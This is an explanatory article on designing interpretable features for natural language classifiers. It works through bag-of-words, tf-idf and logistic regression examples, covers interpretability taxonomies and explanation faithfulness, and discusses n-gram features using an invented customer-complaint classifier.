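# Interpretable feature design for natural language classifiers

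## How a text classifier uses features

Interpretable feature design means choosing the inputs of a text classifier so that a person can state what each input means and check its value against the text. A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories. Text classifiers can filter spam, detect the language of a web page, attribute an anonymous pamphlet to an author, or sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. They work on measured properties of a text, called features, rather than on the text itself. One such feature is whether the word "awful" occurs.

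We can describe a text classifier as two steps. The extraction step turns the text x into a list of feature values, f(x). The decision step turns that list into a verdict, g(f(x)), which is a label or a probability. A classifier is traceable when a person can follow both steps for a given text, from passage to feature value to verdict. No decision step can recover information that the extraction step leaves out of the list.

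### From text to feature values

The oldest and simplest extraction step produces a bag of words, which lists the words in a text, or counts them, and ignores their order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same bag of words. A typical program, such as the baseline in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015), keeps the 50,000 most frequent words of the training texts and counts how often each one occurs in a given text. A short message then becomes a list of 50,000 numbers, nearly all zero.

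Raw counts give a lot of weight to words that occur in nearly every text. Tf-idf weighting (term frequency–inverse document frequency) corrects for this by multiplying two quantities. In *Natural Language Processing*, Singh (2024) defines the first as 1 + log₁₀(count) for a word that occurs in the text, and the second as log₁₀(N/df), where N is the number of texts in the collection and df is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 1,000 messages, the second quantity is 0.30 for a word that occurs in 500 of them, 2 for a word that occurs in only 10, and 0 for a word that occurs in all of them, which therefore has no effect. The lecture notes *Text Classification* (2026) instead use the word's share of the text as the first quantity, and then pass the results to the same simple classifiers. A tf-idf value is slightly harder for a person to check than a count, because it requires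 the whole collection rather than just the message.

Features can be single words or other properties of a text. In the textbook chapter *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) represent a film review with six numbers: its count of words from a list of positive words (3), its count of words from a list of negative words (2), whether it contains "no" (1 for yes), its count of first- and second-person pronouns (3), whether it contains an exclamation mark (0 for no), and the natural logarithm of its length (4.19).

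### From feature values to a verdict

A linear classifier multiplies each feature value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The product of value and weight is the feature's contribution, the amount it adds to the score of that one text. Logistic regression, the most common classifier of this kind in what follows, also adds a constant, the intercept, and then squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1:

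score = intercept + (weight₁ × value₁) + (weight₂ × value₂) + …

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 gives a probability of exactly 0.5, and the usual rule is to answer "yes" above that. With the weights that Jurafsky and Martin chose for illustration, the six contributions are 7.5, −10, −1.2, 1.5, 0 and 2.93. The intercept adds 0.1, which brings the score to 0.833 and the probability that the review is favourable to 0.70. It is a little odd that this result depends so much on the review's length, which contributes 2.93. Without it, the probability would fall to about 0.11.

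Suppose a company wants to separate complaints from its customers' other messages. It uses a logistic regression over a bag of words that records only whether each word occurs. The weights are +0.9 for "refund", +1.4 for "late", +0.3 for "not", −1.6 for "thank" and 0 for every other word, and the intercept is −0.5. A customer writes, "My refund was not late this time, thank you."

| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution |
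|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 1 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| late | 1 | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| not | 1 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| thank | 1 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| my, was, this, time, you | 1 each | 0 | 0 |
| intercept | | | −0.5 |
| **Score** | | | **+0.5** |

A score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.62, so the classifier wrongly labels the pleased customer's message a complaint. The largest contribution towards "complaint" is 1.4 from "late", which the customer negated. The extraction step recorded "late" and "not" as separate entries with nothing to connect them, so "not" added 0.3 instead of cancelling the 1.4. If "late" had contributed nothing, the score would have been −0.9 and the probability 0.29.

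Removing the 0.9 for "refund" instead lowers the score to −0.4, which also reverses the classification, so the arithmetic alone can't show which feature is at fault. A person has to read the sentence to see that the message is about a refund and does express thanks, and that only the value for "late" suggests something the sentence contradicts. The error is in the extraction step, and a feature for the phrase "not late" would fix it.

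The score is the logarithm of the odds of a complaint, which are the probability that the message is a complaint divided by the probability that it is anything else. The word "late" has a weight of 1.4, so its presence adds 1.4 to the score. This multiplies the classifier's estimate of the odds by e^1.4, or about four, whatever else the message contains.

### Where the weights come from

Nobody sets such weights by hand. In training, a program fits them to a collection of texts that people have already labelled. It starts with all weights at zero, computes a probability for a labelled text, and measures the error by the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. For the film review above, the loss is 0.36 if the review was in fact favourable and 1.2 if it was not. The program then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

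change in weight = learning rate × (correct label − probability) × feature value

where the correct label is 1 or 0 and the learning rate is a small number that the designer picks.

The correct label for the refund message is 0, but the predicted probability was 0.62. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update rule therefore lowers the intercept and the weight of each word in the message by 0.062. Across nine words and one intercept, this lowers the score by 0.62, to −0.12, and the probability falls to 0.47. The message is now classified correctly, but for a poor reason. The rule can't identify which word caused the error, so it lowers all their weights equally. As a result, "my" and "time" have become slight evidence against a complaint, while "late" keeps almost all of its weight.

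Training on thousands of other messages then raises and lowers the weights until they settle. Jurafsky and Martin explain that the loss for logistic regression has a single lowest point, so training does not get stuck in a worse solution because of its starting values. The final weights are a compromise across the whole training collection. The +0.3 for "not" may have come from messages by customers whose parcels had not arrived.

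Without a penalty on large weights, training tends to overfit the collection. If one courier's name happens to occur only in complaints, its weight will grow very large, even though the next customer to mention that courier may be praising it. Designers therefore add a penalty, usually L1 or L2. An L2 penalty grows with the sum of the squared weights and leaves many small weights. An L1 penalty grows with the sum of their absolute values and sets many weights to exactly zero, so a reader has far fewer features to interpret. The invented classifier, in which four words count and thousands do not, looks like the product of a strong L1 penalty.

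A classifier can fit its training texts by accident, so researchers report its accuracy, the share of texts it labels correctly, on held-out texts that were not used in training. They commonly keep two held-out sets, one for choosing between versions of the classifier and one for measuring the final accuracy. Jurafsky and Martin warn that a designer who looks through the test texts for ideas about features will overestimate how well the classifier performs. This is a particular risk when designing features by hand, which consists largely of looking through texts. To avoid it, researchers usually leave the test set unread and divide the training set into ten parts. They train on nine parts and check on the remaining one, repeating the process until each part has been used for checking.

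Accuracy can be misleading when one category is rare. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a pie company that searches a million tweets for the 100 that mention its pies. A classifier that labels every tweet "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate but finds none of the 100. Recall is the share of the texts in a category that the classifier correctly assigns to it. Here it is 0 for the pie tweets and 1 for the rest. Balanced accuracy is the average of the recall in each category, so this classifier scores 0.5, the same as tossing a coin would on average.

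### Features that a network learns

A bag-of-words classifier treats "refund" and "reimbursement" as unrelated features, so if only "refund" appeared in its training data, it has no weight for "reimbursement". Embeddings address this problem. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network uses to represent a word or a whole text, and the network learns these numbers from the contexts in which words appear. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate the idea in *Embeddings* with "ongchoi", a word most English readers do not know. Someone who reads that ongchoi is sautéed with garlic and served over rice, and that its leaves are eaten with salty sauces, will conclude that it is a leafy green, because spinach and chard appear in similar contexts. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar embeddings, so a classifier that takes embeddings as input can handle a word absent from its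 training data if that data included words with similar meanings.

A classifier can represent each word as a list of numbers. A person can interpret the simplest lists because each number counts how often some other word occurs nearby, so "cherry" has a high number for "pie" and a low one for "computer". Short, dense lists of a few hundred numbers per word perform better, but no one can say what the 47th number stands for, so no one can check it against the text.

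Jurafsky and Martin describe a neural network as many logistic regressions stacked on top of one another, with each layer's outputs serving as the next layer's inputs. The two-step scheme still fits, since the last layer makes the decision and the layers below it extract the features, but the network learns those features itself. A language model predicts the next word of a text, which is also classification, with one category for every word in the vocabulary. Large language models are very large neural networks trained on this task with enormous amounts of text. A user can ask one to label a message as a complaint or not. Jurafsky and Martin call this method powerful but note that the model may be unable to explain why it chose its answer.

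### Why hand-made features went out of use, and why the question returned

For decades, designers had little alternative to creating features by hand. Logistic regression, which was in use in statistics by the 1960s and reached language processing in the 1990s, could only assign weights to features that people supplied. Designers studied the training texts, drew on linguistics, and added features to correct the errors of an early version. They could automate some of this work with templates, such as one that creates a feature for every pair of neighbouring words, but it still took a great deal of labour. *Deep Learning Based Text Classification* (2020) also points out a deeper limit, which is that features fixed in advance cannot take full advantage of a large training collection. Training on another ten million film reviews would make the six weights in the textbook example more precise,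 but it would not add any new features.

Neural networks removed both the labour and the limits of designing features by hand, but they did not replace older methods everywhere at once. In 2015, *Character-level Convolutional Networks* still treated traditional methods, which it defined as a hand-made feature extractor followed by a linear classifier, as worth competing with. A year later, *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* reported that a deliberately simple model matched recent deep networks on several tasks, and questioned whether problems like sorting reviews were hard enough to distinguish the two. By 2025, *The Text Classification Pipeline* described most modern text classification as using deep neural networks.

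*Enhancing glass-box methods for part-of-speech tagging and text classification* (Suvanto, 2025), a thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, compiles the accuracy of classical and neural methods on two tasks. On film reviews, classical methods scored between 0.873 and 0.912 and neural methods between 0.860 and 0.965. On telling transcribed speech from written prose, classical methods scored between 0.834 and 0.927 and neural methods between 0.931 and 0.973. The best neural network beat the best classical method by about five percentage points on each task. Suvanto cautions that the scores of large language models may be inflated, since their training data may have included the test texts.

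People want classifiers to be interpretable as well as accurate. Suvanto observes that hardly anyone considered interpretability important before deep networks arrived. Many classical methods were interpretable to some degree without anyone having aimed for it, so people noticed the loss only after networks had replaced them. By then, the uses of classifiers had also changed. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) lists healthcare, criminal justice and finance among the fields where a wrong decision has serious consequences and somebody has to account for it. Accuracy figures also failed to reveal some faults. Jurafsky and Martin recount a 2018 test in which Kiritchenko and Mohammad gave 200 sentiment classifiers pairs of sentences that differed only in a first name. Most of the classifiers rated the sentence with the African American name as more negative.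 In a linear classifier over words, an auditor could have looked up the name's weight.

Researchers have responded in two broad ways. Most of the methods that Madsen and colleagues survey keep the network and add a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision. Critics object that these explanations can be false, and Suvanto notes that different methods often give conflicting explanations of the same model. The other response is to choose input features that a person can read. Suvanto did this with a linear classifier over words and short phrases. It scored 0.925 on the film reviews and 0.953 on the speech task, above every classical method in the comparison and within four points of the best network.

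## What makes a feature traceable and interpretable

In a linear classifier over words, a person can find each word in the text and then add up the contributions. Many other classifiers considered interpretable let a person inspect only one of these two steps. Each step can be readable or opaque, which gives four cases that differ a good deal in what a person can learn from them.

### Why a trace needs both steps

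| | Readable decision step | Opaque decision step |
|---|---|---|
| Readable features | Words in a linear classifier | Words or word pieces in a neural network |
| Opaque features | Embeddings in a logistic regression | Embeddings in a neural network |

Only the top left cell gives a complete trace. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) uses such classifiers, linear models over tf-idf values, as a reference for the evidence in a text. The procedure separates the words in each text that support the predicted label from those that count against it, then ranks each group by contribution.

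A neural network can receive the same readable words as input, but nobody can work through by hand what it does with them, because the effect of "late" depends on the rest of the message in complicated ways. *Interpreto* (2025), a software library, offers ten methods for explaining such networks. In its demonstration, a network assigns the emotion "joy" to a sentence and the software highlights "thrilled" as the main reason. The library reports whole words by default, since the pieces into which networks often split words can be hard to interpret. Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) claim in *What You Read is What You Classify* that no easily understood explanation method exists for inputs like text. That seems too strong, but the need for explanation methods shows that readable inputs alone don't make a network interpretable.

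Buckmann and Hill (2024), in *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers*, built the reverse arrangement, in which the decision is traceable but the features are not interpretable. They ran each sentence through a small language model, took the 4,096-number embedding from its final layer, and fitted a logistic regression to it. With 100 training sentences per task, average accuracy over 17 tasks was 0.80, against 0.77 for GPT-4, a standard benchmark at the time that newer models have since overtaken. The decision step uses the same formula as the refund example. With larger training samples, a version that used fewer than five of the 4,096 numbers often did about as well as the full one. A person could compute every verdict of such a classifier by hand but could not tell what in the sentence led to it, because nobody can say what the chosen numbers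 measure.

The bottom right cell offers neither kind of help. It is also less separate from its neighbours than the table suggests, because the same network can fall in three of the four cells depending on which part we call the features. If we count the words as the features, everything after them is an opaque decision step. If we count the output of the second-to-last layer as the features, the decision step is readable but the features are opaque. If we divide the network somewhere in between, both are opaque. Some part of the network is opaque wherever we divide it, so the fact that a classifier "takes words as input" or "ends in a linear layer" is weak evidence that it is interpretable.

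Madsen and colleagues similarly observe that so-called white-box models are often only partly transparent. One of their examples is a network that answers questions about a paragraph by first producing a short program, such as one that finds some passages, filters them and picks the largest number. A person can read the program but can't see how the network produced it.

### How a linear classifier can lose its claim

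In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that people use "interpretable" to mean several different things. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand how training behaves, for example because they can prove that it reaches a single solution. Researchers often call linear models interpretable without examining their features. These models are algorithmically transparent whatever features they use, but they are not simulatable if they have very many features, and not decomposable if the features are heavily engineered.

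Suppose the complaints classifier gets a new feature: the tf-idf total of a message's negative words, divided by the tf-idf total of its positive words and then by the square root of the message's length. This might well raise accuracy. The feature would still have one weight and one contribution, but a manager who reads that its value is 0.41 would learn almost nothing about the message. Lipton adds that linear models often need such features to compete with neural networks, which can work on raw or lightly processed inputs. In improving the classifier, the designer may therefore lose the interpretability that made a linear model attractive.

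The loss of simulatability matters less for tracing a single prediction. Nobody can survey 50,000 weights, but the refund message involves only nine words. Lipton allows for this by distinguishing the size of a whole model from the amount of calculation one prediction takes. A reader can follow a single prediction if the calculation is short, but needs some grasp of the whole model to anticipate how it will treat next month's messages.

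*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) repeats his condition on inputs and adds that cumbersome features fail it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses his three notions, but it counts linear models as decomposable because each feature has a weight whose size and sign show its contribution. By that reasoning, Buckmann and Hill's regression on 4,096 unnamed numbers would also qualify. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) uses 17 engineered features to decide whether one sentence follows from another. It uses logistic regression partly because each coefficient directly measures a feature's importance. Seventeen weights are easy to survey, but the features measure surface similarity enriched with semantic knowledge, and a coefficient for such a measure helps only a reader who knows what a similarity of, say, 0.6 means.

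### What "interpretable" can mean for a feature

If the inputs matter this much, we need to know what makes an input interpretable. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) reviewed 106 papers that used the phrase "interpretable feature" or an equivalent, all published since 2015 in 19 leading conferences and journals. Forty-nine claimed to produce interpretable features. Only 30 of the 106 offered any definition or measure, and seven of those took the term to mean features that people had chosen or made, or features resembling them. In the only paper that measured interpretability directly with users, Yadav and colleagues gave 35 people the definition and formula of each feature and asked them to compute its value on new data.

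Zytek and colleagues replaced the one word with a list of properties. The examples in the table are invented for the complaints classifier.

| Property | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | The name uses words and codes that the reader knows | "contains 'refund'" rather than "w2107" |
| Human-worded | The wording is what the reader would naturally use | "does not mention a refund" rather than "contains 'refund': FALSE" |
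| Understandable | The feature refers to something real that the reader can reason about | a length of 66 words rather than its logarithm, 4.19 |
| Meaningful | The reader has reason to expect a link with the verdict | "mentions a late delivery" rather than "contains 'Tuesday'" |
| Trackable | The reader can connect the value to the raw data behind it | a count of angry words, with each one highlighted in the message |
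| Simulatable | The reader can recompute the value | the number of exclamation marks rather than "anger: 0.7" |
| Abstract concept | The feature combines simpler measures into an idea that the reader already uses | "urgency", which adds the number of exclamation marks to the count of "now" and "immediately" |
| Predictive | The value correlates with the correct label | a courier's name that occurs mostly in complaints |
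| Model-ready | The value has the exact form that the classifier received in training | the tf-idf value of "refund", 0.034 |

Some of these properties imply others. A human-worded feature is always readable. A simulatable feature is always trackable, since nobody can recompute a value without knowing which data it came from. A model-ready feature is always model-compatible, a tenth property meaning only that the classifier can accept the value without an error.

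None of these implications holds in reverse. "Contains 'refund': FALSE" is readable, but few people talk like that. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes features that are trackable but not simulatable, meaning that a reader can trace a feature's value to the passage behind it but could not have calculated the value from the passage. The system distinguishes machine-written from human text using a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a network's internal numbers as a longer list in which most entries are zero for any given text. For each influential entry, the interface shows an automatically generated description and the entry's contribution, and shades the parts of the text that activate it.

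An interpretable feature can still be a bad one if it is not both meaningful and predictive. The courier's name may predict complaints in the training data for no reason that a reader would accept. The word "complaint" looks like an obvious feature, but it may predict very little if satisfied customers keep writing "no complaints". Both features are readable, understandable and simulatable, so a person can state what they mean and check their values.

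### A readable model that confused its users

The taxonomy grew out of fieldwork in five areas. *Sibyl* (2021) gives the most detailed account. For that paper, Zytek, Liu and colleagues worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county who decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse. The county was introducing a linear regression model with an L1 penalty and 461 features, such as the ages of the child and parents and the outcome of earlier reports. The model estimates how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years and turns the estimate into a score from 1 to 20.

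The model was interpretable by the usual standards, because people had made its features and named them in plain English. Yet when three teams received the score without any explanation in a trial session, all had reservations about using it, and one wished it knew how the score was produced. The researchers then built an interface that listed each feature's contribution, and 13 screeners tested it on invented data. They found the list helpful in 91.8% of 73 case analyses, far more often than any other display.

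The list also confused screeners. One saw that missing dates of birth for two parents had lowered the risk score, "which I can't imagine is protective". That feature is readable and understandable, but it isn't meaningful. Age appeared both as a number and as true-or-false entries for age bands, so one band could contribute a lot while the number contributed nothing. Screeners also found "true" and "false" hard to interpret and said there were too many factors. In response, the researchers merged the age entries and summed their contributions, rewrote false entries as true statements ("child does not have siblings"), and displayed ten features by default.

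Zytek and colleagues later concluded that most of the confusion and distrust came from the features rather than from the model or the type of explanation. The figures in the earlier study support this only weakly. Screeners gave a reason for low trust in 12 answers. They mentioned confusing information in two, a key factor missing from the model in three, and disagreement with the score in three. Among the 41 answers that explained higher trust, the most common reason was that the score matched the screener's own intuition. The study did not test whether better features led to better decisions, but it does show that a linear model with hand-made features and plain-English labels can still puzzle the professionals meant to use it.

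### What carries over to text

Zytek and colleagues limited their taxonomy to tabular data, where each row is a case and each column a feature, and to time series converted into that form. They considered text different enough to need its own discussion. Most of the properties still apply to text with little change, and tracing a value back to the raw data is often easier. A word count comes from a message that the reader can usually read in full, so highlighting the counted words is enough to show where the number came from.

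A word can change meaning from one text to another, whereas a column in a well-kept table, such as "age of child", means the same in every row. A feature that records whether "late" appears has the same value for "my parcel is late" and "my late husband", so a reader can recompute the value correctly and still be misled about what it records. Two careful readers may also disagree on the value of a feature that calls for judgement, such as "asks for money back". Researchers can test this by measuring how often readers agree.

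A bag of words also worsens the screeners' trouble with true-or-false entries, because it contains thousands of them and nearly all are false. The screeners' interface measured contributions against the average case. With that method, if "late" has a weight of 1.4 and occurs in a tenth of all messages, the word contributes −0.14 to the score of every message without it. If the designer instead calculates each contribution as value times weight, absent words contribute zero, so a display can leave them all out and still add up to the right score.

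Finally, designers can reverse some of the processing when they display a feature, as Zytek and colleagues recommend for tables. A classifier may need the tf-idf value of "refund", but a reader will find it easier to understand that the word occurs twice. The feature's contribution to the prediction stays the same.

### Traceability, faithfulness and explanation

Such rewording can hide what a feature contains. Zytek and colleagues warn that a developer could fold race into a broad concept called "socioeconomic factors" and hide its effect on a prediction. The equivalent in a text classifier would be to include customers' first names in a group called "form of address". The group's contribution would be calculated correctly, but an auditor looking for bias would miss the names.

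Traceability is a property of classifiers, whereas faithfulness is a property of explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning, and plausible if it convinces people. They illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using it would make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany the correct answers, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the system reached its answers.

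For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human judgement cannot establish faithfulness. Buckmann and Hill's evidence therefore measures plausibility. To explain a classification, they deleted one word at a time and measured how far the sentence's embedding moved relative to the boundary between the categories. They then compared the results with their own annotations of 30 sentences. The rank correlation with one author's annotations was 0.31 for single words and 0.66 when they deleted whole grammatical phrases (1 would mean the same order). If the classifier decided for bad reasons, faithful explanations should differ from those annotations.

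In a traceable classifier, the score is the sum of the contributions, so the complete list of them is faithful to the decision step by construction. Anyone can verify this by erasure, a test that removes a supposedly important part of the text and checks the effect. Deleting "late" from the refund message lowers the score by exactly 1.4, its listed contribution. A shortened list can lose this property. Showing only "refund" and "late" would leave out "thank", which made the largest contribution and was the only word that pushed the score the other way. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking. They point to attention, a set of weights inside many networks that indicate how strongly the network draws on each word. Researchers had accepted attention as a built-in explanation until several studies cast doubt on it.

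Buckmann and Hill's explanations are post hoc, so they may not match the classifier's own calculation. Lipton says the main advantage of such explanations is that they work on opaque models without reducing accuracy. He also warns that people may tune them, deliberately or not, to be plausible but misleading. For example, he notes that universities have attributed admissions decisions to "leadership" or "originality" when those words often disguised discrimination.

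Traceability also commonly means keeping records of the data, model version and output so that someone can later reconstruct what happened. Legal duties to keep logs concern this meaning. A company could log every message and probability from a large neural network and still be unable to explain a single verdict. If it ran a fully traceable linear classifier but retrained it every night without saving the old weights, nobody could trace last week's decisions. The taxonomy's trackable features involve the link between one value and its source, which is narrower than either record-keeping or explaining a verdict.

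### Interpretable to whom

A feature that is clear to one reader can be useless to another. Zytek and colleagues distinguish between developers, theorists, ethicists, decision makers and the people affected by a decision. A developer debugging the complaints classifier wants the tf-idf value of "refund" exactly as the classifier received it. A clerk who sorts the messages would rather read "mentions a refund twice".

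Decision makers also differ in how much detail they want. In online education, teachers preferred abstract concepts such as "participation" to separate counts of homework attempts and hours of video. Surgeons and other clinicians found an average heart rate less useful than the original signal. Security analysts preferred the raw network logs to the features that researchers had calculated from them, because they had to investigate the specific addresses in the logs anyway. A summary is therefore not always easier to interpret than the details, and the designer of a text classifier has to find out whether its users want a feature such as "angry tone" or the sentences it is based on.

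Not all readers care how the model works. The screeners in *Sibyl* showed almost no interest in this and used the explanations to learn about the case in front of them. The word "positive" was also a problem because a positive contribution raised the risk score, which is bad news to a screener. The interface called these features "risk factors" instead. This suited its readers, but a display designed around what readers want to know about a case can stop matching what the model calculated.

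The fieldwork offers little evidence about the people affected by decisions, because Zytek and colleagues worked mostly with decision makers. Lipton suggests that to contest a decision, such a person would need clear reasoning based on falsifiable claims, and some way to have the decision changed if those claims turn out to be false. The customer with the refund could use a statement like "your message counted as a complaint partly because it contains the word 'late'". She can check it against her message, point out that she wrote "not late", and ask for a correction. She would have nothing to dispute if she were told that the 2,107th number of her message's embedding was unusually high.

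## Single words and phrases as features

Words make good features largely because people can find them in the text and so dispute them, as the customer could with "late" in her own message. But how closely a feature matches the text depends on choices the designer makes before training: where one word ends and the next begins, which spellings count as the same word, which words to leave out, and whether to record a word's presence or its count.

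### From the page to a list of words

A program first splits a text into tokens, the units it counts. *An interpretable method for automated classification of spoken transcripts and written text* (Wahde, Della Vedova and colleagues, 2023) presents the classifier behind the speech results in Suvanto's thesis. The classifier distinguishes sentences in radio transcripts from sentences in Wikipedia. Its tokenizer splits text mainly at spaces and keeps each word as it stands. It found 1,484,934 different tokens in the training sentences, while the default tokenizer of scikit-learn, a programming library, found 972,896. With single words as features, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.947 with its own tokens and 0.939 with the default ones. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of texts assigned to a category that belong there, and is high only if both are high. The default tokenizer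 also drops apostrophes and single letters, so "wasn't" becomes "wasn", which a reader will not find in the original text.

Lower-casing merges "GREAT" with "great", so the rarer spelling gets the same weight as the common one. Suvanto lower-cased film reviews for this reason. Lower-casing rarely confuses a reader, but it also merges "US" with "us" and removes the capitals that customers use for emphasis.

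Stemming cuts the endings off words so that related forms share one feature. Lemmatization has much the same effect but uses the dictionary form, such as "dance" for "dancing". Stems are harder to read than dictionary forms. One of the classifiers in Fürnkranz, Mitchell and Riloff's late-1990s paper *A Case Study in Using Linguistic Phrases for Text Categorization* sorted web pages from computer science departments using stems such as "scienc" and "comput". A reader can guess the first, but the second might stand for "computer", "computing" or "compute". A stemmer that removes "-ly" also turns "lately" into "late", so "your service has been excellent lately" would gain 1.4 towards a complaint. Removing endings can also discard useful evidence. Fürnkranz and colleagues expected "student at" to occur more on students' own pages and "students at" more on department pages.

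Stop words are common words, such as "the" and "is", that designers remove because they carry little meaning. But whether a word carries meaning depends on the categories. When the task was to identify students' home pages, the best clues in the sentence "I am a student of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University" were "I" and "am", because every page in the department was likely to mention students and computer science. Many stop lists also contain "not". If a program removes stop words before it forms phrases, "refund was not late" becomes "refund late", which means the opposite.

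Designers usually drop words that occur only a few times in the training texts, because a weight learned from three messages may reflect chance. When Wahde and colleagues raised the minimum from 3 occurrences to 100, the number of single-word features fell from 481,452 to 45,096, while the F1 score fell only from 0.947 to 0.941. Dropping rare words can still mislead someone who reads a single classification. If "flabbergasted" is the angriest word in a message but falls below the cut-off, it contributes nothing to the result, and a good display would mark it as unknown rather than neutral.

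A feature can record either whether a word is present or how many times it occurs. If "late" has a weight of 1.4, "late, late, late!" contributes 1.4 when the feature records presence and 4.2 when it records a count. A reader can confirm presence by finding the word once, but has to go through the whole message to confirm a count. Wahde and colleagues use counts, divide the total by the number of words and phrases in the text plus one, and then add a small correction that depends on the text's length. The division shrinks all contributions in a text by the same factor, so it doesn't change their order or direction. The correction, however, can change the result in a close case, even though no word in the text accounts for the change.

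### Choosing among the words

Forty-five thousand words are still far too many to review, and most have little to do with complaints. A designer can shorten the list by scoring how strongly each word is linked to complaints and keeping those with the highest scores. Suppose 200 of 1,000 training messages are complaints and "late" occurs in 100 messages.

| | Complaint | Other message | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
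| Contains "late" | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Does not contain "late" | 140 | 760 | 900 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

If "late" had nothing to do with complaints, we would expect about 20 complaints among the 100 messages that contain it, the same fifth as in the whole collection. The chi-squared statistic measures how far all four counts lie from such expectations:

χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected = 80 + 20 + 8.9 + 2.2 = 111

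Mutual information measures how much we learn about the category by checking for the word:

MI = sum of P(w, c) × log₂( P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) )

where the sum again runs over the four cells, P(w, c) is the share of messages in a cell, and P(w) and P(c) are the shares in its row and column. For "late" the result is 0.064 bits. Our uncertainty about whether a message is a complaint is 0.72 bits here (a fair coin toss has 1), so checking for "late" removes about 9% of it. A courier's name that occurs in three messages, all of them complaints, scores only 12 on chi-squared and 0.007 bits on mutual information, because so few messages contain it.

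Neither score shows whether a word is evidence for or against a complaint. "Thank" would also rank highly because it is rare in complaints, so a bare list of the chosen words would mix the two kinds of evidence. Both scores are also calculated for each word separately. Francisco and Castro (2020) point out in *Discriminatory Expressions to Improve Model Comprehensibility in Short Documents* that such filters select features without regard to the classifier that will use them, so the chosen set may not suit it.

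An L1 penalty selects words during training instead. Training then minimises the average loss plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights, where λ is a number that the designer picks. A word's weight stays at exactly zero as long as

| average of (correct label − probability) × feature value | ≤ λ

The left-hand side is the pull of the training texts on that weight. Before any word has a weight, the intercept gives every message a probability of 0.2. The pull on "late" is then (60 × 0.8 − 40 × 0.2) / 1,000 = 0.04, and the pull on the courier's name is 3 × 0.8 / 1,000 = 0.0024. With λ at 0.01, only "late" receives a weight.

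As more words receive weights, the probabilities improve and the pull on each remaining word changes. A word can therefore end up with no weight because other words already account for the same messages. This keeps lists short, but a missing word may still be related to complaints. The same problem arises with correlated features in general.

### What single words miss

Some distinctions cannot be made with single words, however the words are selected. For the message "I am writing about my late father's account," the word "late" contributes 1.4 and the intercept −0.5, so the classifier assigns a probability of 0.71 to a complaint. A clerk who sees "late" highlighted will spot the mistake at once, which is a real benefit of a traceable classifier, but correcting it is harder. A lower weight for "late" would make the classifier miss genuine complaints, and a new feature for "late father" would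 not cover "late mother."

Synonyms cause the reverse problem. Customers also write "delayed", "overdue" or "still hasn't arrived", and each expression needs its own feature and enough training messages to give it a sensible weight. Designers can merge synonyms using a thesaurus or dictionary, but two expressions with the same meaning can be evidence for different categories. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) found that people writing British parliamentary statements use "UK" more often, while language models tend to write "United Kingdom", so a detector that merged the two would lose a useful clue.

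Negation was the problem in the refund message. An old trick marks every word between a negation and the next punctuation mark, which turns "not late this time" into "not", "NOT_late", "NOT_this" and "NOT_time". Plain "late" no longer occurs, so the score falls from 0.5 to −0.9 even before "NOT_late" has a weight of its own. The trick is crude because it also marks "time", which the customer did not negate, and would produce "NOT_late" from "not only late but also damaged".

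### Repairing the refund message

A phrase feature targets the error more precisely. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so a bigram is a run of two. Suppose the designer adds the bigram "not late" with a weight of −1.9 and keeps the other weights fixed.

| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 1 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| late | 1 | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| not | 1 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
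| not late | 1 | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| thank | 1 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| intercept | | | −0.5 |
| **Score** | | | **−1.4** |

The probability of a complaint drops from 0.62 to 0.20, and the message is now classified correctly. This time the classification changes because of what the customer said about lateness, whereas the training step lowered every weight in the message by the same amount.

However, the explanation is now a little harder to read. "Late" still contributes 1.4 towards a complaint, although the customer wrote that her refund was not late. The entries for "late", "not" and "not late" all describe the same two words, so a reader has to add all three to see how the classifier treats the phrase (−0.2 in total).

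Longer n-grams make this worse. With runs of up to three words, "late" appears in six features of this message: "late", "not late", "late this", "was not late", "not late this" and "late this time". Some classifiers treat each feature as independent evidence and so count the same word repeatedly. Fürnkranz and colleagues suspected that this had made one of their classifiers overconfident, because a page that matches one phrase about being a student will probably match several others in the same sentence. Logistic regression fits all its weights together and can compensate for the overlap, but each weight then means less on its own.

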